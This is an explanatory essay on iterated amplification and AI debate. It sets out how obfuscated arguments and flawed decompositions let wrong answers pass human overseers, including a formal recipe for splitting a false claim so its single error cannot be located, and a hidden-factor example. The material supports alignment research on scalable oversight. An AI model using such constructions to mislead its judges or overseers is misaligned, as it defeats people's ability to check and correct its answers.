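# How a bad decomposition can hide a wrong answer in iterated amplification

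## How iterated amplification answers a question by splitting it

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model to answer questions that are too hard for the people who train it. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones, the current version of the model answers those, and the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) and tested it on five toy algorithmic tasks, using a short program in place of the person.

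Iterated amplification can fail when the person's split includes a question that the model cannot answer. Every small answer can then look right while the assembled answer is wrong, and nobody can point to the mistake. To see where this can happen, we need the details of the loop and the argument that it should produce correct answers.

### Questions that nobody can mark

Machine learning needs a training signal, which is an indication of how well the model did. For some tasks a program can supply it, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For others people supply it, by labelling pictures or judging whether a car drives well. Christiano and colleagues wanted to address harder tasks, which they call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, designing a transit system and managing the security of a large computer network.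 No single person can do such a task well or judge someone else's attempt at it. Real-world outcomes could in principle supply the signal, but for a transit system each data point takes about ten years.

Developers who lack the right training signal usually use a measurable substitute. User satisfaction, for instance, is a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society as long as nobody optimises for it very hard. A model trained to maximise it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Iterated amplification is an attempt to build a real training signal for the hard task from tasks that people can still judge.

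### One round

Suppose a family of four is going to the coast for a weekend and wants to know whether the train or the car is cheaper. The model cannot yet answer this reliably in one go, so the person asks it three smaller questions: what four return tickets cost, what the fuel costs there and back, and what parking costs for two days. The model answers £96, £27 and £30. The person adds fuel and parking to get £57, compares that with £96, and writes down "the car, by £39".

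In the amplification step, a person works with a model and can call on it several times. In the usual notation, H is the person, X is the model, and Amp(X) is the two working together. The step produces a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A), where Q is the original question, the Qᵢ are the sub-questions, the Aᵢ are the model's answers to them, and A is what H concludes. H can read A₁ before choosing Q₂, so H doesn't have to plan the whole split in advance.

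The next step is distillation. Developers take the pair (Q, A) from the transcript, here the question about the weekend and the answer "the car, by £39", and train X by ordinary supervised learning to produce A when given Q. This leaves out the sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues count that as a strength, since the model may find a more efficient route to the answer than the person's piecemeal one. It also means that anyone who later asks the trained model the question gets an answer without the working.

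To save human time, the 2018 design includes another model, H′, which learns from the transcripts to imitate how the person chooses sub-questions and draws conclusions from the replies. H′ then runs the amplification steps that produce X's training data. It has to keep learning throughout, because X's replies change as X improves. Splitting a question and combining the replies is easier to learn than answering the whole question, so H′ should need far fewer examples than X does.

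AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, uses a similar cycle. It searches ahead with its current network, then trains the network to predict what the search found. But in Go the rules determine who won, so a bad habit eventually loses games. Iterated amplification has no such outside score, and the only standard of a good answer is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines replies. Suppose parking really costs £90 and the model said £30. The person still gets a total of £57 and picks the car when the right answer is the train, and that answer enters the training data with nothing to mark it as wrong.

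### From one split to a tree

At first, X answers at random and doesn't help H. H can answer some questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use it to answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple pieces, and X learns those answers too. Amp(X) stays slightly better than X as X learns to match it. The lead can be small. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of the model working together do "10% better" than one copy alone, the result is still worth training on.

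Now suppose that after some rounds the model answers train-or-car questions directly, and the family asks where it could spend a weekend for under £400. H asks the price of a room in each of several towns and the cheapest way to get to each. The model answers each travel question in a single line. Nobody asks about tickets, fuel and parking this time, because the model has already been trained on answers worked out from those questions. A few rounds later, the model may answer the weekend question directly too, and H may use that answer to plan the whole summer.

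The implicit tree contains all the questions someone would have to ask if they split every sub-question down to the simplest ones. Its leaves are the questions a person can judge without splitting them. If each question has b sub-questions and there are n levels of splitting, the tree has bⁿ leaves. With three sub-questions per question, ten levels make 59,049 leaves and twenty make about 3.5 billion. Nobody writes this tree out, and each amplification step still takes one person and three calls to the model, however many levels lie below it.

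One of the toy tasks from 2018 takes a fixed way of shuffling 64 items, σ, and asks where item x ends up after 32 shuffles. Because σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x)), two calls to a model that can handle 16 shuffles are enough. The first call finds where x goes after 16 shuffles, and the second finds where that result goes after 16 more. The full tree would have 32 single shuffles as its leaves, but the training procedure only goes down one level.

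### Why the answers should be correct

The argument for trusting an answer at the top of such a tree is by induction. Let Sₙ be the set of questions that the model answers correctly after n rounds. People can answer the simplest questions themselves and the model learns those answers, so Sₙ soon contains the leaves. Now take a question Q that the model cannot yet answer. The argument needs four premises.

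- **Splitting:** the person chooses sub-questions whose correct answers settle Q.
- **Sub-answers:** the current model answers every one of those sub-questions correctly, so that each Qᵢ is in Sₙ.
- **Combining:** the person draws the right conclusion from the sub-answers.
- **Distillation:** the next model gives the assembled answer when somebody asks it Q directly, and it does not lose the correct answers it already had.

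If the premises about splitting, sub-answers and combining hold, the assembled answer to Q is correct. Adding distillation puts Q in Sₙ₊₁. The method is attractive because, with enough repetition, the set comes to include questions that no person could answer or check, even though each person involved did only a manageable amount of work. The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the premises.

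Most of the early discussion concerned what the person must be able to do. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the research, names two assumptions. The first is that a person can break a piece of the task into clear smaller components. For example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" can be split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The second is that a person can do very small instances of the task, such as telling whether one line of a log file is suspicious.

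The premise about sub-answers concerns the model, and it is the one most likely to fail without anyone noticing. H has no list of what is in Sₙ, and a sub-question can be short, clear and obviously relevant even when the model cannot answer it. Christiano and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring the training questions to cover every sub-question that comes up along the way, which they leave to the system's designer to arrange. But coverage only guarantees that the model has practised on questions of that kind, not that it can answer them.

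In the toy tasks, the splitting program had a partial safeguard. To find the distance between two points in a network, it asked the model for the first stop on the route, then checked in the network whether that stop was next to the starting point. If it wasn't, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. This check works because the program has direct access to the network. A person comparing two transit designs has no such record for checking the model's estimate of how many passengers a line will carry in twenty years.

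The premise can also fail in a milder way. A correct answer at one level of the tree needs several correct answers at the level below, so Amp(X) does slightly worse on questions at depth d + 1 than X does at depth d. If three sub-answers are each right 99% of the time, independently of one another, all three are right about 97% of the time. These errors are noise, and better training can reduce them. But when a sub-question is beyond the model, further training on the assembled answer doesn't help, because it only teaches the model to repeat whatever its guess led to.

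### HCH, factored cognition and debate

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is Christiano's name for the ideal that iterated amplification approximates: a person answers a question with the help of other people, who can each consult further people, without end. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that if training makes a model M imitate Amp(M), then a model with nothing left to learn satisfies M = Amp(M), and unfolding that equation gives a person consulting people who consult people. The equation holds only for a perfect predictor, which by Hubinger's account would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real models fall short of this, sometimes by a lot. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives the example of chess, which HCH could play flawlessly by assigning every possible line of play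 to a different branch of the tree, while a trained model that must reply quickly could not. So the model's direct answer may be wrong even where HCH would reach the right one.

Research on factored cognition asks whether a tree of people could answer hard questions. The non-profit Ought gave this name to solving problems through many small tasks, each done with little knowledge of the whole. In a thought experiment from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but run so fast that their replies seem instant. Each copy can delegate to 100 more, which puts 10,000 people on the second level, and so on. The factored cognition hypothesis holds that every question can be broken down in this way into easier ones that determine its answer, until the only questions left are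 ones a smart person can handle in fifteen minutes. Christiano and colleagues took encouragement from human organisations, which often do much better than any one member could. That is suggestive at best, since organisations also check their work against the world. As late as October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes it as an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed. Even when a good split exists, the person may not be clever enough to find it. The *Guide* warns that progress might stop at the first level of difficulty where the hypothesis fails. That would be the benign outcome, because developers could see it happening.

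Debate addresses the same difficulty by setting two models against each other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which both models see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. In their example the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow this one line of objection, without listing beaches or average temperatures, until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A debate therefore traces a single path down the tree, whereas an amplification step covers one question and the sub-questions immediately below it. One path can stand for the whole tree only if the opponent,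 in trying to win, steers towards the weakest branch. This also means the person doesn't have to find the split. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as empirical. They observe that basic amplification relies on a similar claim, that lying is harder than questioning a lie. But a debater can only refute an error that it can find, and researchers who tested debate soon ran into obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know that there is a mistake but neither can say where.

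## Arguments known to be wrong whose error cannot be found

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in every role. They wanted rules under which someone who knows little physics could get correct answers from two people who know more, even though one of the two is trying to mislead. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reasoned that if no such rules work for human experts, training models with superhuman expertise will also be hard.

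### Debates about floating ice

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that call for understanding more than calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. Judges had at most ten minutes to read a debate. The team wanted them to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, because the aim was for honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage.

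Good judges were hard to find. The team began with workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who tended to rush. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano reported similar trouble with workers from another site, Positly, and wrote a screening test in response. To pass, a candidate had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, because anyone who solved all the physics problems might have found the debate questions too easy.

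In the 2019 debates, even clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour and could question the debaters did not reliably reach the right answer. Much of the trouble came from letting debaters write whatever they liked, which allowed the dishonest one to dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak parts of the argument. So the team introduced a structure in which each debater supports a position with two to four short claims, the other side objects to some of them, and the debate moves on to a single disputed objection. This repeats until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to decide.

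Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. A debater might use "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble when defending one claim, and the ice alone when defending another. To prevent this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which claim would be attacked. People can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had seen only the early rounds could answer instead, or the debaters could agree to go back and replay.

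One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes met an early case while playing both sides of a debate about two pipes that squirt water. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step contained the error. A judge might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but a debate is supposed to be decided by one small claim, not by the judge's overall impression of two large arguments.

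By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published example trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and its dishonest answer is supposed to follow from the dishonest answers to the questions below it. They could see no easy way to find the flaw except by looking at every node, and at the early forks it was unclear even which half of the tree contained it.

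An honest argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano also drew partial trees for two correct answers. One tree had about 30 nodes with less than half of the argument expanded. At the leaf where the debaters disagreed most, one gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. The other tree, for an iceberg puzzle, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. They expected the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular node.

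The evidence for such arguments is weaker than later papers might suggest. Barnes told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, in April 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person with practice could probably produce them in general. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the authors replied that they had not tested this systematically. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in Barnes's experiments, and infer that debaters are likely to end up using it in some settings. But they refer to the same experiments, so this isn't independent support.

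Some later debates between people went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had debaters, most of them competitive student debaters, argue about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and more skilled debaters should miss less. But these debates were probably an easy case for avoiding obfuscation. Both debaters could read the whole story and quote from it, and an argument about a story of roughly 28,000 characters is unlikely to be too large to search.

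### When an argument counts as obfuscated

For Barnes and Christiano, an argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and three further conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that going through it in any simple way is unlikely to turn up a flaw.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

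The definition covers arguments in which neither debater knows where the error is. It therefore leaves out ordinary deception, in which the dishonest debater hides an error that the opponent could find.

In a matching class of honest arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is right. But the argument depends on so many of its steps that even a few flaws would invalidate it, and it is too large for anyone to find those flaws by random search. The dishonest debater says that the argument contains enough flaws to invalidate it, but claims not to know where they are.

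Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who thinks a serious flaw is unlikely enough to trust it, and another who thinks a flaw is likely enough to reject it. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps and the obfuscated one has a single false step. A judge who checks ten random steps in each will miss the false step 99% of the time and see only correct steps in both.

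Neither obvious fixed policy works for the judge. Accepting every argument of this kind gives up soundness, the requirement that a method reject false answers, while rejecting them all gives up completeness, the requirement that it accept true answers the model knows.

The honest debater could get around this problem by persuading the judge that the opponent should be able to point to a flaw if there is one. The opponent's failure to do so would then count in the argument's favour. So the definition also requires that the honest debater can't persuade the judge of this. The claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true, or may know it for a reason that is hard to explain, such as an intuition from having seen many similar problems.

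### Splitting a false claim

Barnes and Christiano also state the problem exactly, with a construction in formal logic. It uses statements of the form "A implies F", written A ⇒ F. Such a statement is false only when A is true and F is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

Suppose a debater has to defend F, which is false. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, as far as either side can tell, and makes two claims:

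- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F, which is false, so they can't both be true. If A is true, claim 2 is false, because F is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true. So exactly one of the claims is false, and an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can only guess which.

The debater can now defend each claim in turn. To defend claim 1, the debater picks another statement B with a 50% chance of being true, and claims:

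- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To defend claim 2, the debater picks a statement C in the same way, and claims:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair does imply the claim above it. If B ⇒ A is true, and its truth implies A, then A follows.

Exactly one of the four new claims is false. When A is true, claims 1.1 and 1.2 are both true because their conclusion is A. Claims 2.1 and 2.2 both have the conclusion A ⇒ F, which is false in this case, so each is false exactly when its premise is true. Only 2.1 has a true premise if C is true, and only 2.2 does if C is false, so one of them is false either way.

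If A is false, then A ⇒ F is true, and so are 2.1 and 2.2, the two claims that have it as their conclusion. Only 1.1 is false if B is true, and only 1.2 is false if B is false. As long as A, B and C are like independent coin flips to the debaters, each of the four claims has a one in four chance of being the false one.

The odd-looking form of the second split matters. If the debater had defended A more simply, with B and B ⇒ A, the tree would contain an extra false claim whenever A was true and B false, and the opponent might find it. In general, the construction splits a claim X into D ⇒ X and (D ⇒ X) ⇒ X, where D is a new 50–50 statement. Both parts are true when X is true, and exactly one is false when X is false. So each new level doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one that is false.

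After n levels of splitting there are 2ⁿ leaves, and the chance that any given leaf is the false one is 1 in 2ⁿ. At twenty levels, that is about one in a million. An opponent who follows a single path down the tree has the same chance of reaching the error, because they have to guess right at every fork. The honest debater can describe the situation precisely by saying that A is 50% likely and that if A is true, then A ⇒ F must be false. Barnes and Christiano had added a rule to let debaters make conditional statements like this, but the statement still doesn't show which half to attack.

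The same recipe also works in ordinary language, though less neatly. The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. For example, B ⇒ A is certainly true if A is true, and true half the time if A is false. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. It should also be substantial enough that, if it is false, being allowed to assume it would help the debater support the answer. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many useful false claims to argue from.

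A debater can hide a numerical error in a similar way. Barnes and colleagues described a counting problem in earlier work, in which the debaters can count small intervals exactly but can only estimate the total for large ones. Suppose the true total is 1,000, and the dishonest debater claims 1,008. When asked about the two halves, the dishonest debater takes the best estimate for each, say 500, and adds 4 to both. At the next level the excess is about 2 per quarter, then about 1 per eighth, and soon it is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the range is split into 1,024 small intervals, there may be about eight errors among them. An honest debater who has to guess which part to examine at each split will reach an interval with an error less than 1% of the time, even though both debaters knew from the start that 1,008 was wrong.

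### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano introduced the problem with an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number with two large prime factors, and no one knows an efficient way to factor such numbers. It is much easier to show that the number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself. The debate question is "Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?", where "no" means that the number is itself prime.

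The honest debater reports that a primality test, T, classifies the number as composite. The debater then proves that T is reliable by showing that a lemma L is true and that L implies T is always correct when it classifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that the tested number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The debater picks X so that these two claims seem about equally likely to be true.

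The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Someone who could always tell which side to challenge could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly narrowing the range. The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the steps in the honest proof must be wrong, without saying which. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each debate arrives at a statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. The statement is always correct when the argument is honest, and when the argument is dishonest it is wrong only in the rare case where the path has led to a factor.

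Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a version with more than two branches. The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 1 to x into several intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. When the opponent challenges one interval, the dishonest debater divides that one too. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test, a fast primality test, to be confident that a factor exists, but neither can efficiently find the interval that contains it.

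Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look too different. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and a mistake in it should be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The honest debater could probably explain this to the judge. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that there isn't one, whereas the honest debater's failure to produce a factor would mean very little. Judges could also learn to distrust any argument that depends on a search nobody can carry out.

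The physics arguments worried them more, because they could see no such giveaway. Mathematics isn't always safe either, and they point out that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### How much debate can establish

The 2018 case for debate drew on a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory it takes to solve or check them. Time that grows like n² or n³ with the length n of the question is polynomial and counts as manageable, while time that grows like 2ⁿ is exponential and soon becomes unmanageable.

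NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A polynomial-time judge can handle these by reading one argument. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge can handle all of PSPACE by watching a debate between two perfect players.

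A long computation shows where this power comes from. Suppose a debater claims that a computation of about a trillion steps ends in a certain state. The debater states what the computer's memory holds at the start, midpoint and end. If the final state is wrong, one of the halves contains an error. The opponent picks that half, the debater states its midpoint, and so on. After forty rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check.

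This works only if the judge can read the whole state of the computer. Otherwise the debater can describe the midpoint vaguely and decide later what the description meant. Cross-examination deals with this by letting the opponent ask an earlier copy of the debater about one bit of the state at a time. According to Barnes and colleagues, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Debate therefore seemed able to establish any answer backed by an argument in which people could follow each step, even if nobody could read the whole argument.

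Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The opponent in the trillion-step example has to know which half contains the error, and may have no way to find out except by running the computation. Irving and colleagues knew that perfect play could be intractable, and nobody expected real models to manage it on every problem. The hope was that a model would represent a hard problem internally in some clever way, and could explain the disputed part to the judge without going through the whole argument.

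Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope was too optimistic. If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, they wrote, we can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof of polynomial length that a fast checker, which may flip coins, can verify with little chance of error. (The letters stand for Merlin, who supplies the proof, and Arthur, who checks it.)

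They arrive at MA from the two look-alike arguments. If the debaters can't locate an error, the only way to tell a good argument from a bad one is to check enough of the steps. But anyone able to check that many steps could skip the debate, have both debaters write out their arguments in full, and run a model that imitates a human checker over every line. One reader proposed a similar scheme, in which each debater writes a complete argument in advance and the other quotes from it. The authors agreed that it would work and said it was close to how they imagined running debate in practice. However, it works only for arguments short enough for the debaters to write down.

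MA is still a large class that contains all of NP. It excludes knowledge that a model can use quickly but can justify to a person only at enormous length. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay from June 2024, makes the same point about computation: a version that people can judge may have far too many steps for the AI to produce, even when the version that an AI can judge is quite short.

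Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could check line by line. The expert thinks in concepts that make the argument short, and trusts those concepts partly from experience. Spelling the argument out in simpler terms makes it long and gives it a structure that doesn't match the expert's reasoning. If someone slips an error into this longer argument, the expert's concepts may not help find it.

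*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this problem the main way that debate training could fail to give answers close to those its designers intend. Expanding the whole debate would expose the bad argument, but the debaters lack the computing power to do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that researchers are actively looking for a form of debate that avoids the problem.

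### Could the honest debater just call the argument suspicious?

An honest debater who can't find the error can still say that something is wrong with the argument. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the honest debater then open a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The authors agreed that this was the obvious next step.

They worried that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. A physicist who has solved many similar problems might say that one way of setting up this one feels messy and another feels clean. This can be sound judgement, but it doesn't break down into steps that a judge can check. Barnes gave Filan a similar example. In a debate about mechanics, she might notice that an argument uses forces where energy would usually be simpler, and find that a bit suspicious. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable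 argument looks like, and judges will often be in that position. So a dishonest argument can succeed even if the opposing expert finds it suspicious, as long as the expert can't explain why to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might identify an obfuscated argument. The first is that its structure differs from the reasoning that would lead anyone to believe the conclusion. Honest arguments can have this feature too, because a debater who reached an answer by intuition has to justify the intuition or build a longer argument without it. The second is that the argument is long and depends on many steps all being right. The partial trees for the physics puzzles show that honest arguments can also have this feature.

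This problem arises because debate is much better at drawing out conclusions that a model reached by step-by-step reasoning than patterns it learned from data. A debater could in principle defend a rule of thumb by claiming that it worked on each half of the training examples and inviting the opponent to challenge either half. But a model has no record of how its rules did on every example, so the opponent wouldn't know which half to challenge. The authors looked to learning the prior for help, a proposal for putting what a model has learned from data into a form that people can assess. They also thought that the problem might limit iterated amplification, which has no opponent to say that something is wrong.

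## How the hidden error enters amplification

Barnes and Christiano dealt almost entirely with debate in their 2020 post on obfuscated arguments. When a reader asked in the comments how the problem would affect iterated amplification, one of the two promised a separate post and gave a short version of the argument. According to this reply, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a decomposition can lead to a wrong answer, and without unpacking the entire tree, people can't always distinguish it from a tree that used a good decomposition and got the right answer.

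Another reader later couldn't find the promised post and asked whether it was still a draft, and whether the problem was the main reason research interest in iterated amplification had declined. Neither question got a reply there, so the original argument is only a few sentences long.

In January 2021, Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher writing in a personal capacity, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* that amplification will arrive at the wrong answer if the decomposition chosen during it happens to be obfuscated. He offered this as an intuition. He wasn't sure it would be a problem in practice, thought existing robustness techniques might handle it, and said he was very confused about how the two interact.

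Neither version explains how the error gets from the decomposition into the trained model. The definition of an obfuscated argument also needs adjusting, because it refers to two debaters who both know the conclusion is wrong, and amplification has no debaters. The part that applies to amplification is a large set of sub-answers, each very likely to be right, with one wrong answer among them that nobody can find.

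### A number with a hidden factor

Let N be the product of two different, very large primes, and let the question be "Is N prime?" The right answer is no, and a model can find this out without knowing either factor. If an odd number p is prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^142 by 143 leaves a remainder of 114, so we know 143 isn't prime without having to find its factors, 11 and 13. A few composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1, so practical tests such as Miller–Rabin are a little more elaborate. A computer can run such a test on a number with hundreds of digits in well under a second.

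The person doing the amplification step doesn't think of this test. They remember that every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, and decide to look for one. The square root of 143 is just under 12, so they only need to search from 2 to 11. They could ask whether there is a factor in each of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 and 10–11. The correct answer is "no" for the first four pairs and "yes" for the last, which contains 11. If the correct answer were "no" for all five, 143 would be prime.

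Now suppose N has 600 digits. The person divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root, which has 300 digits, into 1,024 ranges of about equal size. Exactly one of N's two prime factors is smaller than the square root, so only one range contains a factor. Each range holds more than 10²⁹⁶ numbers, too many for the model to search. Given what the model can compute, the factor is equally likely to be in any of the ranges.

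The person asks whether the first range contains a factor of N, and the model answers no, which is sensible because that answer has a 99.9% chance of being right. The model answers no for every other range for the same reason. The person now has 1,024 "no" answers, which together cover every place a factor could be, and correctly reasons that if all of them are true, N is prime. They write down "yes, N is prime". Developers add the question and this answer to the training data, and distillation trains the model to give the same answer.

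Before the round, the model would have answered correctly if asked directly whether N was prime. But the person never asked, because in an amplification step the person asks the model smaller questions instead. So the model's correct answer appears nowhere in the transcript, and training replaces it with the wrong one.

The argument that amplification gives correct answers rests on four premises. Only the one about sub-answers failed, and it failed in one place out of 1,024. The person chose sub-questions that settle the original question and drew the right conclusion from the sub-answers, and distillation worked as it should.

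### What the next model learns

The error does more harm than one wrong training example among many would, because the person, or the model that imitates the person, will use the same split for every large number. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 large primes and 1,000 products of two large primes. The model's quick test can classify nearly all of them correctly. The split into ranges labels all 2,000 as prime, because the model outputs "no" for every range, whether or not it contains a factor. A new model that learns these labels perfectly will misclassify every product, so accuracy on the set falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

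In the inductive argument, the set of questions that the model answers correctly grows from round to round, but here it loses 1,000 questions. The errors can then spread to questions higher in the tree. For example, RSA encryption needs a number that is the product of two primes. If the person later asks whether N would work for an RSA key, and the model wrongly answers that N is prime, the person will reject a suitable number.

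Barnes said on AXRP (2021) that a method like this is meant to produce an overseer who knows everything the model knows and can therefore oversee the model adequately. In the example, the overseer is the person working with the model, and on this question the two together do worse than the model alone.

Training the model on more questions about ranges would not fix the error, even if the developers somehow had a million of them with correct labels. About 977 of the labels would be "yes". Nobody knows an efficient way to predict which ones, so the model has no pattern to learn, and always answering "no" would be 99.9% accurate. More training of this kind makes the model more confident in "no", which is the answer that causes the problem.

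While the ranges are small, the model can learn to answer correctly, if necessary by trying each number in turn. The ranges grow over successive rounds, and the trouble begins when the model can no longer do the work in the time it has for one answer. It then gives the answer that is nearly always correct. There is no visible sign of the change, because the wording of the questions, the form of the answers and the score on a random sample all stay practically the same.

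Unpacking the entire tree would reveal the error. If people kept splitting every range into 1,024 smaller ones, they would reach single numbers after about a hundred levels. The question at each leaf would then be whether one particular number divides N, which a patient person can settle by long division. The answer at one leaf would be "yes". But there are more than 10²⁹⁹ leaves. A computer that did a billion billion divisions a second would need more than 10²⁸¹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

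Many people know that factoring is hard, so they might notice that they were asking the model 1,024 questions it couldn't answer. Barnes and Christiano had the same reservation about their RSA-2048 example for debate. The problem would be less obvious in other cases. Suppose a company wants to know whether anyone has broken into its network of 1,024 computers. The model can detect from the total traffic leaving the building that one of the machines is sending out data, but it can't identify which one, because each machine's logs look normal when read separately. A person might split the question by machine, as a sensible security team might do anyway. The model will then report 1,024 times that it found nothing wrong, and the person will conclude that the network is secure.

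### When the model answers in probabilities

A "yes" or "no" answer leaves out some of the model's information. If the model gives a probability instead, it reports a 1 in 1,024 chance that any given range contains a factor, which is exactly right given that information.

The person still has to combine them. If they treat the ranges as independent, they multiply:

(1,023/1,024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.37

They conclude that N has a 37% chance of being prime, but the correct figure is 0. Multiplying is valid only when learning whether one range contains a factor wouldn't change the chances for the others. Here, a factor in one range rules out a factor in the rest, so we have to add the chances instead. The chance that there is a factor somewhere is 1,024 × 1/1,024, which is 1.

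The number of ranges makes little difference, since ten give 35% and a million give 37%. Someone who had to choose would still choose "composite", but with only 63% confidence, even though the model was sure of it to begin with. If the 37% is used to answer questions further up the tree, the false doubt carries over into those answers.

In practice, the model's replies also make it hard to tell prime N from composite N. When N is prime, the model detects this with a quick test and reports a 0% chance of a factor in each range. When N is composite, it reports about 0.1%. If the model rounds to the nearest percent, it gives the same 1,024 replies in both cases.

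Barnes and Christiano ran into the same problem in debate, so they added a rule that lets debaters make an answer conditional on earlier ones.

The same rule works for the ranges. The model gives the first range a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the factor. Assuming that it isn't there, the second range has a chance of 1 in 1,023, the third 1 in 1,022, and so on. By the last range there is nowhere else for the factor to be, so the chance is 1. The probability that none of the ranges contains a factor is then

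1,023/1,024 × 1,022/1,023 × … × 1/2 × 0/1 = 0

and the person correctly concludes that N is composite. They still have no idea where the factor is. If the model had to name a range by this route it would name the last one, and it would probably be wrong.

Conditioning is easy enough within a single split, because the person reads each answer before asking the next question and can pass the earlier answers along. It is harder when the dependent questions are in different parts of a tree. Factored cognition relies on each worker needing to know only a little about the whole task. Workers on separate branches don't see each other's answers, and including every earlier answer in each question would bring back much of the complexity that splitting was meant to remove. Someone could pass along only the relevant answers, but they would first have to know which ones are relevant.

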